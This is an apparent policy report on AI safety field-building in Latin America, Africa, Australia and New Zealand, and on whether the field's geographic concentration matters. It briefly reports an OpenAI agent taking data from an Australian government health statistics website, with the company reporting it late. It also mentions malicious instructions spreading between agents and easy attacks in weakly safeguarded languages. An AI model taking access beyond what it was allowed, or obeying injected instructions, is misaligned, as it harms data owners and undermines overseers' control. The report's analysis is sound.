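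The Spain-based Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales also studies Latin America, and has worked on how Argentina could feed itself if a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption blocked sunlight. This work gives it a way to reach civil protection agencies, which already plan for disasters but may never have thought about AI.

### Why two early programs ended

Condor Camp was a residential program that introduced Brazilian university students to AI safety and other catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy recorded two grants to it, of $301,197 and $652,465, for a total of about $954,000. That total exceeds the rough estimate of $800,000 for all of the funder's field-building in Latin America, so the estimate is too low.

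*AI Safety Camp South Africa*, a funding proposal by Condor Camp, reports that about 4% of the group's Brazilian participants had jobs or fellowships in AI safety, 23% had done some research and 25% were building local communities. If the three Brazilian camps had about 20 students each, 4% would be two or three people. Two alumni wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on the subject at a university in Rio de Janeiro. At the latest camp, 82% of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without it, though people who have just attended a free camp may overestimate its effect.

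The AI Futures Fellowship ran for eight weeks in January and February 2024 at ITAM, a private university in Mexico City. Each fellow worked on a project with a mentor and could meet visiting AI researchers from abroad.

Both programs had closed by mid-2026, and neither seems to have published its reasons. Condor may have had trouble keeping staff, since a program that helps people find jobs abroad can easily lose its own leaders to such jobs. One of its organizers left while it was preparing the South African camp, and its co-founder Renan Araujo works for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Funding was not obviously the problem, since Condor's second grant was more than twice its first.

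The Mexican fellowship depended on foreign researchers returning every winter. People also disagreed about who such programs were for. Sandra Malagon, a Mexican organizer, objected that local people had trouble feeling included at effective altruist venues in Condesa, a fashionable neighborhood popular with foreigners. In response to her questions, the ITAM organizers said that they ran a university program on AI, unconnected to building an effective altruism community, and that most of their ITAM colleagues were Mexican. A program with few local leaders has nobody to take over when the visitors stop coming, but none of this proves why the fellowship closed.

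A university can also withdraw its support. Condor helped students in Rio start a group in July 2023. According to *1 year update on impactRIO, the first AI safety group*, the students' university wanted to become a center for AI in Latin America, but it objected to the group's existence and temporarily withdrew all support. The group had never become an official club. Founders should get a university's commitment in writing, preferably from someone senior enough to defend the project when a colleague complains.

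### What a weekend can produce

In 2026 Apart Research held a hackathon for AI safety researchers in the Global South, with 17 in-person hubs. Teams had 48 hours to write a short research report. In *Running the Bogotá Hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, a Colombian political scientist explains how someone without technical training can organize a hub in six weeks. Of the Bogotá hub's 179 applicants, 33 came on the first day and 25 submitted a report. Most had never done AI safety research.

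The Bogotá hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per participant, and seven meals made up almost half of that. Apart Research paid nearly all of the cost and handled the judging and prizes centrally. The organizer was unpaid and considers that the real limit. Participants wanted to continue afterward, but nobody was employed to help them.

Apart reserved prizes for each region, so the number of winners is a poor way to compare the hubs. The share of projects in the top 20% of all 216 submissions is fairer:

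| Hubs | Projects | In the top 20% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Six others in Latin America | 34 | 8 | 24% |
| Five in Africa | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| Five in Asia | 52 | 10 | 19% |

Bogotá did very well for a first attempt. Six speakers stayed on as mentors, which probably helped, though 11 projects are too few to be sure. The African hubs, in Cape Town, Johannesburg, Harare, Lusaka and Dodoma, did about as well as the average entrant. There were no hubs in the large cities of Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya.

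AI Safety México ran hubs in Mérida and Guadalajara at the same time and let people elsewhere take part remotely. This reached more of the country but took more organizing. Only one of the two hubs' 14 projects made the top 20%, so a group with few mentors may do better to keep them in one place. The group also works between events. The directory *Comunidades & Organizaciones* mentions VIGÍA, the group's project to track AI regulation in Mexico.

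### Cape Town, Nairobi and West Africa

Cape Town has the strongest base for AI safety in Africa. AI Safety South Africa ran the city's 2026 fellowship on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work with each other and with people. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded the fellowship and supervised the research, the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative was a partner, and the format came from a fellowship that Principles of Intelligence, a research nonprofit, had already tested. A small organization elsewhere could also get most of a program from partners if it has someone local to run it.

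The Condor Camp held in South Africa in November 2024 was a more expensive way to start, costing $61,004 for 24 participants, or about $2,540 each. More than half of that went on the venue and catering. Two participants later worked on evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute through the Cape Town group. Condor Camp also asked participants what was keeping them out of the field. The number who named a lack of knowledge fell from 15 before the camp to eight afterward, while the number who named a lack of funding rose from five to ten. The camp seems to have taught participants about the subject and made them more aware of how little funding there was to work on it.

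The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers through seminars and fellowships, and it emphasizes law and policy more than most bootcamps do. Its founder, Cecil Abungu, co-wrote *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), which argues that even countries that will never build such systems could suffer from their misuse or failure.

Kenya was a founding member of the network of state AI safety institutes in November 2024. It seems to take part through existing government bodies rather than a testing institute of its own. So far it has mostly contributed to tests that other countries designed. Membership gives Kenyan officials access to other countries' methods, but they need staff who can use those methods. Lending the government two or three researchers from ILINA or a university would cost little and might let Kenya propose the next test.

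West Africa has less work aimed at catastrophic risk. In Ghana, the Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology works on subjects such as fairness and AI for health. Nigerians have contributed a good deal to safety tests in African languages, and volunteers in Nigeria run discussion groups. Neither country seems to have an independent safety organization with many paid staff.

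The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organization, works at the level of the whole continent. It publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how governments around the world protect people from harm by AI. Its staff also wrote much of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), together with researchers from the Ghanaian lab, the University of Cape Town and ILINA. They make five proposals:

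- policies that protect the rights of the people most exposed to harm
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

The institute would matter most, because it could run the tests and employ the people existing programs train. But African governments would have to agree on where to put it and who pays, and there is no sign yet that they have. Researchers in Cape Town or Nairobi could start with the language tests without anyone's permission.

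### Three strategies for influence

Latin Americans in AI safety have followed three main strategies, which also describe much of the work in Africa. Some join institutions in North America and Europe and try to influence the field from there. Others want the region to build its own models and computing centers. A third group adapts methods from abroad to local problems. Brazilians call this *antropofagia* (cannibalism), a term from the modernist artists of the 1920s, who wanted to devour European culture and turn it into something Brazilian.

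**Joining** has the clearest results for individuals, such as the five BAISH members with full-time jobs. Some people in the region think it is the best choice for most newcomers, because the strongest opportunities are in the US, China, Britain and the EU. They may be right about any one person, but the region's programs keep losing the people who could supervise the next class.

**Building in parallel** has attracted the largest investments. The Chilean research center CENIA coordinates LatamGPT, an open model trained on text from the region in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. Its backers include the Latin American development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud business, so even this project depends partly on an American company. The project gives local engineers experience training a model. But its developers don't seem to have published any systematic safety tests, and nobody has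 shown that owning the model gives Latin American governments more influence over OpenAI or Google. A safety group could offer to test the next version before release, which would help CENIA and give the group practice on a real model.

**Adapting** has produced the most original research, including the Brazilian test MiJaBench. Much remains to be done, since no Spanish test of hate speech seems to match it in size and there is apparently nothing similar for Quechua or Guaraní. Supporters of adapting argue that weak safeguards in local languages make Latin America an easy place to find attacks that work everywhere. That argument now applies mainly to open-weight models, but the case for local work on cybercrime or poorly protected health databases doesn't depend on it.

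Small groups should probably work on adaptation, because it needs local knowledge and relatively little computing. But their research doesn't have to be about language. The multi-judge paper from Buenos Aires would have been just as useful coming from Berkeley, and it didn't need to be limited to Argentine problems.

### AI laws that leave out the frontier

The main AI laws and bills in Latin America are modeled on the EU AI Act. They sort uses of AI by risk, ban some and require companies to be open about others. Peru's 2023 law and 2025 regulation were the first binding general rules on AI to take effect in the region. Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico have bills.

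They leave out most of the Act's provisions on the most capable models. None sets a threshold of computing power above which extra duties apply, and none mentions loss of control. The provisions that come closest to addressing catastrophic risk are the bans on autonomous weapons in the Peruvian rules and the Brazilian bill.

This is understandable, because Peru has little leverage over OpenAI, whereas the EU can threaten to shut a company out of a market of about 450 million people. But even without much bargaining power, a government can require anyone who sells AI to its ministries to report serious incidents and allow independent tests, and it can hire a few people to read the results.

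Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, goes furthest. It sets rules for general-purpose models, uses the term "systemic risk" and requires reports of serious incidents. The Senate weakened the bill before approving it in December 2024. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, the senator in charge of the text removed worker protections at the request of the national industry confederation.

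The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies:

- The Chamber held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025.
- Its leaders planned a vote for May 27, 2026, but missed that date, as TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) recounts.
- In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections.
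- On October 1, Maturana (2026), in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, found the bill still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

By early December there was no sign of a vote. A newly elected Chamber takes over in February 2027, so the bill's supporters may soon have to persuade many new deputies. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* also raises a legal difficulty with how the bill assigns regulatory powers. Brazil's constitution generally requires proposals for new federal agency duties to come from the president, but this bill came from a senator.

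The bill wouldn't create a safety institute. Two organizations in Rio, the foreign policy think tank CEBRI and the technology institute ITS Rio, have proposed one separately. CEBRI's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* describes a technical body that would look for useful applications of AI as well as risks. It would advise the government but have no power to regulate, and its governance would be independent, with several sectors represented.

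Combining AI promotion with safety testing makes political sense in a country that buys AI from abroad and wants the benefits. But promoting AI is more popular than testing it, so the safety half could end up with a few people and no budget. At the 2025 Paris summit, the government also announced plans for an institute with an environmental focus. Neither version of the institute seems to have a legal mandate or funding yet.

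### What an anchor institution would need

Programs in Buenos Aires, Bogotá and Cape Town have shown they can find and train capable people cheaply, but most of these people then have nowhere local to work. A permanent laboratory could employ some of them and give them time to develop a promising weekend project into two years of research.

The hardest part of setting up a laboratory is finding people who can supervise others. It needs at least two, so that it survives if one leaves. The obvious candidates are emigrants, such as the Colombian alignment researcher at OpenAI who gave the closing talk at the Bogotá hackathon by video. They might consider returning for a job with a team and several years of funding. Until one does, an experienced researcher abroad could supervise remotely and visit a few times a year.

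Computing power is easier to buy. If a powerful chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $100,000 pays for about 40,000 hours, or four or five chips running all year. That is enough to study small open-weight models and test large ones, but far too little to train anything near the frontier, so the laboratory should choose questions that don't require such training.

A university is usually the best host because it has students, a legal identity and often a way to receive foreign grants. Given what happened in Rio, the hosting agreement should settle who owns the equipment, who can dismiss the director and how much notice the university has to give. An independent nonprofit with a university partner is safer if the founders can handle the paperwork, because it can move to another university.

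The last requirement is **years of money**. BAISH's appeal would pay its senior staff for six months, which is too short to persuade anyone to give up a secure job. Below is a rough yearly budget for a laboratory in Buenos Aires, using BAISH's senior salary of $3,000 a month and assuming that junior researchers get half as much:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Three senior staff, one of them for operations | $108,000 |
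| Six junior researchers | $108,000 |
| Computing | $100,000 |
| Office, taxes, travel and reserve | $84,000 |
| Total | $400,000 |

Five years would cost $2 million. The two grants to Condor Camp would have covered more than two of those years. The senior salaries are the least certain item, since someone with offers from abroad may not accept $36,000 a year. Paying all three senior staff $100,000 a year each would bring the five-year total to about $3 million.

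A donor could limit that risk by promising five years of funding but releasing only the first year's money until the laboratory has signed an agreement with a host and hired its first supervisor. If nobody good enough takes the job within a year, the donor has lost only a fraction of the grant, and the rest would be better spent on scholarships until someone does.

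## Winning a government commitment from a small community: Australia and New Zealand

Australia has no leading AI company and only a small AI safety community, but in November 2025 its government announced an AI safety institute. Local campaigners had publicly requested one for more than a year, though it is hard to tell whether the government would have announced it without their campaign.

### Turning a summit text into a promise

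Greg Sadler's charity Good Ancestors, which works on policies against catastrophic risks, coordinates the campaign. Experts sign its letters as Australians for AI Safety. In their first letter, in July 2023, they asked the industry minister, Ed Husic, to take catastrophic and existential risks seriously in the government's plans for AI regulation.

Australia signed the Seoul Declaration at the May 2024 summit, but it is debatable what this committed the country to. The declaration supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programs and similar bodies. Australia's AI Safety Institute now describes it as a commitment to advance the science of AI safety, and the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), at a Sydney university, described a commitment to join the international network of institutes. The campaigners treated it as a promise to build an Australian one, and they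 repeated this whenever a decision was coming up:

- In August 2024, Australians for AI Safety (2024) complained that Australia wasn't contributing to global safety efforts. More than 40 experts backed an institute in a joint submission to a parliamentary inquiry, according to Australian Manufacturing's *AI experts urge creation of National AI Safety Institute*.
- In January 2025, Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) made an economic case to the Treasury. It argued that AI could be worth A$45 billion to A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, and that people would adopt it faster if they trusted it.
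- In March 2025, before a federal election, the campaign published an open letter and a scorecard of candidates' positions. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* also describes tools for contacting candidates who hadn't answered.
- After the election, the campaigners sent the new industry ministers a white paper, which Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* summarizes.

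None of this needed a large staff, and a group elsewhere could copy most of it. The government adopted the campaigners' reading of the declaration. At the announcement, assistant minister Andrew Charlton said Australia had committed in Seoul to an institute and was now delivering it (Ayres, 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*).

### How much did the campaign contribute?

Australians for AI Safety's release *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) presents the decision as a response to the campaigners' calls as well as to Australia's commitments. Ministers mentioned only the commitments. In a radio interview, *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, industry minister Tim Ayres talked about Seoul, cooperation with like-minded countries and Husic's earlier work.

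An internal brief from November 2025 gives a similar reason, that the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitment to work with other countries on safety (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2026). The readable parts don't mention campaigners, but officials blacked out much of the brief before releasing it, so the omission doesn't show that they had no influence.

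Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, also supported an institute, and in a policy paper that month she called it a "no-regret" first step (Chaney, 2025). The Australian Government didn't respond to the parliamentary inquiry until April 2026, months after it had announced the institute, so the inquiry's formal process can't have decided the matter.

The March 2025 letter had also asked for an AI Act with mandatory rules for high-risk uses. A week after announcing the institute, the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws and regulators instead. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the institute replaced a planned advisory body that was expected to develop mandatory rules. The campaigners therefore won an institute, which placed no duties on companies, but not the mandatory rules, which industry had more reason to oppose. The institute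 may have made it easier for ministers to drop the law.

The campaign probably helped keep the government from dropping a vague diplomatic commitment during the eighteen months between Seoul and the announcement, which included an election and a change of minister. There is no good evidence that the campaign was decisive.

The Australian government returned to plans for binding rules in 2026. On July 15, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate AI standards the following year, which SBS described as a shift away from light regulation. On November 10, he promised a safety regulator for frontier AI. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the promise as a response to an OpenAI agent that had taken information from a government health statistics website in June. OpenAI didn't tell the government until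 September.

Companies would have to report incidents quickly, keep their models secure and manage serious risks, or face fines. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) adds that independent experts would check frontier models. Parliament still has to pass these measures. The breach seems to have done more to advance binding rules on frontier models than two years of letters, although the July plan shows the government was already changing course.

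### The institute's money and first work

*Appendix A* of the Australian Government's December 2025 budget update allocates A$29.8 million (about US$20 million) to the institute over four years. Most news reports use A$29.9 million, the sum of the yearly amounts, which presumably differs because of rounding. Spending peaks at A$10.5 million in the second year, and from 2029 the institute gets A$7.9 million a year with no end date. If half of that annual amount paid for staff costing A$200,000 each, the institute could employ about 20 people.

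Britain's institute gets about A$120 million a year, according to Dudley-Nicholson, roughly 16 times the Australian institute's average annual funding and over six times as much per inhabitant. At a June hearing, Senator David Pocock told Ayres that the government was out of step with Australians' concerns about AI. Ayres called the investment substantial and said the institute would grow stronger. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Chaney argued for up to A$100 million a year, mainly to build a new industry.

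Ayres had promised an institute by early 2026, and the internal brief scheduled in-house testing of frontier models for April 30. But in May, ABC News (2026) reported that the institute still hadn't formally opened, and that its first general manager was Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led work on responsible AI at the air force. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) describes a Good Ancestors poll of 139 specialists, who were excited about the institute but worried that bureaucracy would put off good applicants. The government still hired through normal public service procedures.

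By July the institute was testing frontier models "with technical partners", Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech in Sydney. It seems to have published no results from these tests so far, so outsiders can't judge how good the tests are. Charlton also said the team included people who had worked at Britain's institute and Google DeepMind. Its new research lead for safety science was Paul Salmon, a professor who had signed an open letter and publicly supported the campaign for an institute, as quoted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*.

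The institute advises existing regulators but isn't one itself, and its remit ranges from loss of control to unsafe consumer products. Conroy plans to cover both immediate harms and frontier risks, according to ADM+S, an academic research center. That is politically sensible, but 20 people can't do all of it well. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that with so little money the institute would have to choose its subjects carefully.

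### Research groups and a Saturday course

Gradient Institute, an independent nonprofit in Sydney, shows how a local group can benefit from a state institute. It worked with the government on the risks of AI agents that deal with each other. For example, if one company's agent orders goods, another's sets prices and a third's arranges delivery, each may follow its instructions, yet together they can cause a failure that no single company can see or stop. False information or a malicious instruction can also spread from one agent to the next.

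An earlier Gradient report, from 2025, describes other ways such groups fail. If a company uses one agent to check another that runs on the same model, the checker may miss exactly the mistakes the other makes. Agents can also reinforce each other's wrong answers by agreeing too readily. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a July 2026 government release by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, lists the joint project as finished. The institute's other early project, on how people can oversee very capable AI, is with the national science agency, CSIRO.

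The government also drew on researchers from smaller groups, including Gradient, the startup Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs, for the international network's test of models in several languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*).

Timaeus, an international research nonprofit, has a base in Melbourne centered on the mathematician Daniel Murfet. It studies how abilities form during a model's training. The theory it uses predicts that a model will sometimes switch from a simple solution to a more complicated, more accurate one as it trains on more data. If researchers could detect those switches, they might notice a dangerous ability or goal as it appears, before anyone tests the finished model. This is still basic research, and it depends heavily on a few people with unusual mathematical training.

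AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, the main field-building group, runs events and helps newcomers find courses and jobs. Its best-known project is the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a free 14-week course. Participants meet on Saturdays, work in pairs through material from the British bootcamp ARENA, and finish with a project of their own. Teaching can be partly remote, so starting the course in a new city depends more on finding a room and an organizer than on having a local expert.

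The organizers reported that 19 of the 21 people in TARA's first round, held in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025, completed it, at a cost of about A$900 each. That is roughly a third of what an ML4Good bootcamp costs per person, mainly because TARA participants sleep at home. The completion rate is impressive for a course that takes up 14 weekends. The rate doesn't show how many participants found work in AI safety, and there seems to be no independent count. TARA's main advantage is that engineers who depend on their salary can take it without quitting their jobs.

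### What Australians tell pollsters

Australians are unusually worried about AI. In a survey of 23 countries reported by ABC News, they tied for the most negative attitude toward it. Among Australian respondents, 68% feared losing control over decisions that AI made for them, and 81% wanted stronger rules for organizations using it.

In early 2024, researchers connected with the University of Queensland surveyed 1,141 Australians and asked more directly about catastrophe. About eight in ten agreed that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents also ranked preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes as the government's most important task on AI.

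The campaign could show these results to politicians, and Good Ancestors cited public concern in its budget submission. But, as with the polls in France, respondents could agree without giving anything up, and the surveys don't show that many people would change their vote over AI. A follow-up survey in which people rank AI safety against housing and health care would be useful.

### What English, allies and distance change

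Because Australian groups work in English, they can use ARENA's material unchanged, which saves them a great deal of work. The shared language also makes it easy for people to leave, since a Melbourne graduate can apply for positions in London or Berkeley without interviewing in a second language. Australians can usually avoid the H-1B lottery for American work visas because they have their own visa, the E-3, and rarely use up its 10,500 places a year.

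Australia's close ties to Britain and the US mostly help its government. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with both countries and with Canada and New Zealand, and its electronic intelligence agency is one of the institute's technical partners. In May 2026 the institute signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share testing methods and information about risks. Campaigners can also tell ministers that Australia's closest allies already have such institutes, an argument that would carry less weight in Brazil or Indonesia.

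Distance is mainly a problem for research. A flight to London takes most of a day, so few senior people visit casually. This makes a yearly local event more valuable in Sydney than it would be in Paris. The institute now sponsors one such event, the Australian AI Safety Forum.

### Should a small ally rely on British and American tests?

One view is that Australia should help fund Britain's institute and read its reports instead of running its own team. A frontier model is largely the same in Sydney as in London, and Britain's institute has far more staff and had early access to Anthropic's Mythos. On this view, an Australian team with a sixteenth of the British budget will mostly repeat British work, less thoroughly, while taking up companies' time.

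Supporters of a local institute worry about depending on other countries. Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* warns that countries have used dependence as leverage in other areas of security. Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, argued in The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* that without an institute the country could have little say over AI systems that affect its future. Even an ally won't check how a model behaves in Australian welfare offices or whether Australian law covers it.

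The June breach supports this only in part, because it is a better argument for the planned regulator than for more testing. Australia learned about the breach three months late, and from the company. A larger testing team in Canberra might not have found it any sooner, but Australia could have learned of it earlier if there had been a legal duty to report incidents.

It makes sense for Australia to rely on Britain for general tests of new models and spend its own money on a few subjects that others neglect, such as how AI agents interact. It also needs enough experts to understand the British results and notice what they leave out. Good work on a neglected subject gives Britain a reason to keep sharing its results. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes another specialty, checking whether countries keep international promises about AI, though that would need agreements that don't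 yet exist.

### New Zealand

New Zealand's government chose a light approach to AI. In 2024 the cabinet decided to favor existing laws over a new AI act, and the national strategy of July 2025 was mostly about getting businesses to adopt AI. The country has no AI safety institute and seems to have no plan for one.

New Zealand's campaigners also started with less leverage. In Seoul, their government signed a broad ministerial statement but not the leaders' declaration that Australia signed, so nobody could accuse ministers of breaking a promise to build an institute.

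New Zealand's best-known national group, the AI Forum, mainly represents businesses and other organizations that use AI. People interested in catastrophic risk mostly rely on AI Safety Australia and New Zealand or on small local groups. They can move to Australia and work there without applying for a visa in advance, which makes it hard to keep a community going in Wellington or Auckland.

In September 2025 more than 20 academics and other experts asked New Zealand's prime minister and opposition leader to work together on regulating AI. The clearest action in parliament has been on the narrower problem of sexual deepfakes, through a bill by Laura McClure of the ACT party. There seems to be no comparable bill on frontier models.

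Campaigners in New Zealand could start by asking for two or three officials to follow frontier AI full time and an agreement to share results with the Australian institute. A full institute would be a poor first request in a country of about five million people. At NZ$200,000 per person, the officials would cost at most NZ$600,000 a year. A general election was due on November 7, 2026, so campaigners can put the request to a new parliament, which anyone can petition, even with a single signature.

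## Judging whether geographic concentration affects safety

Where people working on AI safety live matters only if it changes what AI companies build or what governments require of them. Location could have this effect in five ways. People in a hub may get more done, and they may learn more about what the companies are doing. People near a government may influence it more easily. A field spread over many places may have more varied ideas, and it depends less on one country's politics and one industry's interests. The first two are reasons to gather in hubs, and the other three are mostly reasons to spread out.

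Nobody seems to have measured the effects of geographic concentration in AI safety. The best evidence is on the productivity of inventors, programmers and academics.

### Do clusters make people more productive?

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) followed 109,846 American inventors and compared their patenting with the number of inventors in the same field and city. Inventors in a cluster twice as large produced about 5% more patents each (an elasticity of about 0.068).

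Inventors in big clusters could patent more simply because promising inventors move there, or because local subsidies attract inventors and also pay for patents. Moretti tested each explanation, but both tests contained errors. The first followed inventors who changed cities, but Wiebe (2026) showed in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* that it didn't use the change in cluster size that came with the move. The second used changes in the number of inventors elsewhere, but because of a coding error it compared different cities with each other instead of comparing each city with its own past. With both errors corrected, there was no clear effect. An effect could still exist, because the data may misclassify some moves and so hide it.

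Coefficient Giving had hired Wiebe to extend the study, which was its main evidence on technology clusters when it made housing policy grants. Wiebe's blog post *Moretti replication published in AER* adds that patents from larger clusters were lower quality, judging by citations. A hub could likewise produce more safety papers without producing more good ones.

Other studies do find benefits. Abou El-Komboz and Fackler (2022), in *Productivity Spillovers among Knowledge Workers in Agglomerations*, studied programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, and estimated that doubling the size of a cluster would raise each person's activity by about 18%. This corresponds to an elasticity of 0.24, but the margin of error is wide (roughly 0.02 to 0.46), and activity isn't the same as useful work.

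Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, used differences in state taxes to test whether the arrival of top inventors causes local inventors to patent more. When a state raises taxes on high earners, some top inventors leave for a reason unrelated to how inventive their destination is. Each additional arrival raised patenting by 6% among inventors already in the area, and by 4% among those who had never worked with the newcomer or for the same organization. The average area received only about 0.4 top inventors a year, so the result may apply better to a senior researcher moving to Warsaw than to one more moving to Berkeley.

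Studies of academics, whose work is closer to most safety research, find less benefit from large clusters. *Spatial organisation of French research from the scholarly publication standpoint (1999-2017)* (2020) found that French cities' scientific output depended on how many researchers they had, with no sign that each researcher produced more in larger cities. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) found that Indian researchers who moved gained citations, but it was unclear whether they published more in the long run.

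*How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) is the most useful study for someone choosing between a hub and home. It compared foreign scientists with American doctorates, some of whom were on the Fulbright program and had to go home for two years under their visas. Scientists in poor countries produced much less research than they would have in the US, while those in rich countries produced about as much. The Fulbright scientists don't appear to be a random sample, but the comparison still suggests that a researcher loses little by working in Zurich or Sydney and may lose a lot in Nairobi.

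A small office may provide much of the benefit of a cluster. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2022), in *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*, studied an American coworking building that randomly assigned offices to 251 startups. Startups within 20 meters of each other were more likely to adopt the same web technology. Those farther apart on the same floor were no more likely to do so than those on different floors. Chance meetings across a region can matter too. Atkin, Chen and Popov, in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, found that such meetings in Silicon Valley substantially increased how often companies cited each other's patents.

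These results apply only roughly to AI safety, because the patent data mostly predate video calls and a safety result has little value until a company or regulator uses it. They give funders good reason to take the disadvantage of leaving a hub seriously, but not enough evidence to estimate its size reliably.

### Access to companies and governments

Without a special agreement, a nonprofit in Berkeley has to use the same public models as one in Prague, because being near an AI company doesn't give outsiders access to its unreleased models.

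Informal conversation is the larger advantage. A comment under *Have we already lost*, a forum essay from early 2026, points out that many worrying behaviors don't appear in small models and that companies publish some findings late or never. An outsider can therefore spend six months discovering something a company already knows. A friend at the company might warn them, within the limits of confidentiality. Regular visits could provide some of this benefit, although people are usually more candid with someone they see every week.

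Work with governments is often easier to do outside the hubs. The work in Brussels, Paris and Canberra would have been difficult to do from Berkeley. Berkeley is also nearly six hours by air from Washington. People who know the local language, ministries and election calendar are useful for this work almost regardless of how productive they would be in a research cluster.

But governments differ greatly in how much they can affect a frontier model. The United States and the EU have power over the leading companies, while a small country acting alone probably can't make OpenAI change a model. A new policy group in Brussels therefore has a much better chance of making AI safer worldwide than an equally good one in Wellington.

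### Dependence on one country and one industry

*Have we already lost* describes the current US administration as openly opposed to "AI safety" and less willing to cooperate with allies. A field with most of its people in the United States is very vulnerable to such a change. Groups in other countries can keep working with their own governments, but they can't replace American regulation of American companies.

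The essay also estimates that Anthropic takes up most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. This is one researcher's impression, but if it is roughly right, the field relies heavily on one company's judgment and commercial success. Opening Anthropic offices in ten more cities would spread people out without reducing this dependence. A community in Warsaw funded by donations from Anthropic shareholders would have much the same problem.

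*Don't just aim for frontier labs* compares AI safety with cybersecurity, whose experts work throughout the economy rather than being concentrated in the companies that build the underlying tools. Banks and hospitals pay for cybersecurity because attacks cost them money. Few organizations yet have a similar reason to pay for work on loss of control of AI, so spreading safety work in the same way would require new customers or regulation as well as new offices.

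### Is there groupthink in Berkeley?

The forum post *AI safety's Berkeley bubble and the allies we're not even* argues that the people with the most influence in AI safety live in one place, share one political culture and rarely hear disagreement. Its main evidence is a public discussion of where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should move. In about 160 comments, people discussed walks, food delivery and ticks, but almost nobody asked which kinds of people they would never meet there.

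The other example is an appearance by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, on the economics podcast EconTalk. Many of its listeners distrust central planners, and the post argues that a warning about AI as an unaccountable new ruler would have suited them better than the usual talk of unaligned optimizers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a related complaint that the field raised the alarm before building a broad coalition.

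This is decent evidence that the Berkeley community has neglected possible allies, particularly conservatives. It is weak evidence of groupthink about AI itself, because people who vote the same way can still disagree sharply about whether interpretability will work.

There is also little evidence on whether research agendas differ by place. People who know both the Bay Area and British hubs say their priorities differ, but there seems to be no published comparison. Reviewers could easily make one by reading 300 safety abstracts without the authors' names and guessing which region each came from. If they did no better than chance, location would probably matter little for the choice of topics.

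Gradual disempowerment, from the Prague group, is the best example of an idea from outside the hubs that changed the debate. But Kulveit had worked in Oxford before starting that group, so his time in a hub may also have shaped the idea. Other work from outside the hubs, such as the Brazilian hate speech test, depended more clearly on local knowledge but hasn't changed how the field thinks about catastrophe.

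Distance alone may not help much even if groupthink is a problem. In the coworking study, startups learned most from neighbors who were different from them, provided they socialized. A group in São Paulo with unusual ideas won't change many minds in Berkeley if the two never meet. Paying for visits in both directions may improve the field's thinking more than opening another isolated office.

### The case for concentration

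Only a few companies train frontier models, and few people can supervise safety research. When these people live close together, a student whose mentor leaves can find another, and a new organization can hire someone experienced without asking them to move. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may need to discuss it with people at several companies before publishing, which is easier if they already know and trust each other.

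Splitting up an established community could also do harm out of proportion to the number of people who leave. *Location Discussion Takeaways* estimates that at least 400 members of the rationality community lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. They were so closely connected that no group could have left without disrupting the rest.

Migration can also help the people who stay. *The Global Race for Talent* (Prato, 2025) found that inventors who moved between the EU and the US increased their patenting by 33% a year, while their former collaborators at home increased theirs by 16%. In Prato's economic model, ending Europe's brain drain through tax cuts speeds up European growth for 25 years but slows it in the long run, because fewer ideas flow back. It also reduces American innovation. If a new center keeps people in Europe, a funder who cares about safety everywhere can't count that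 as pure gain.

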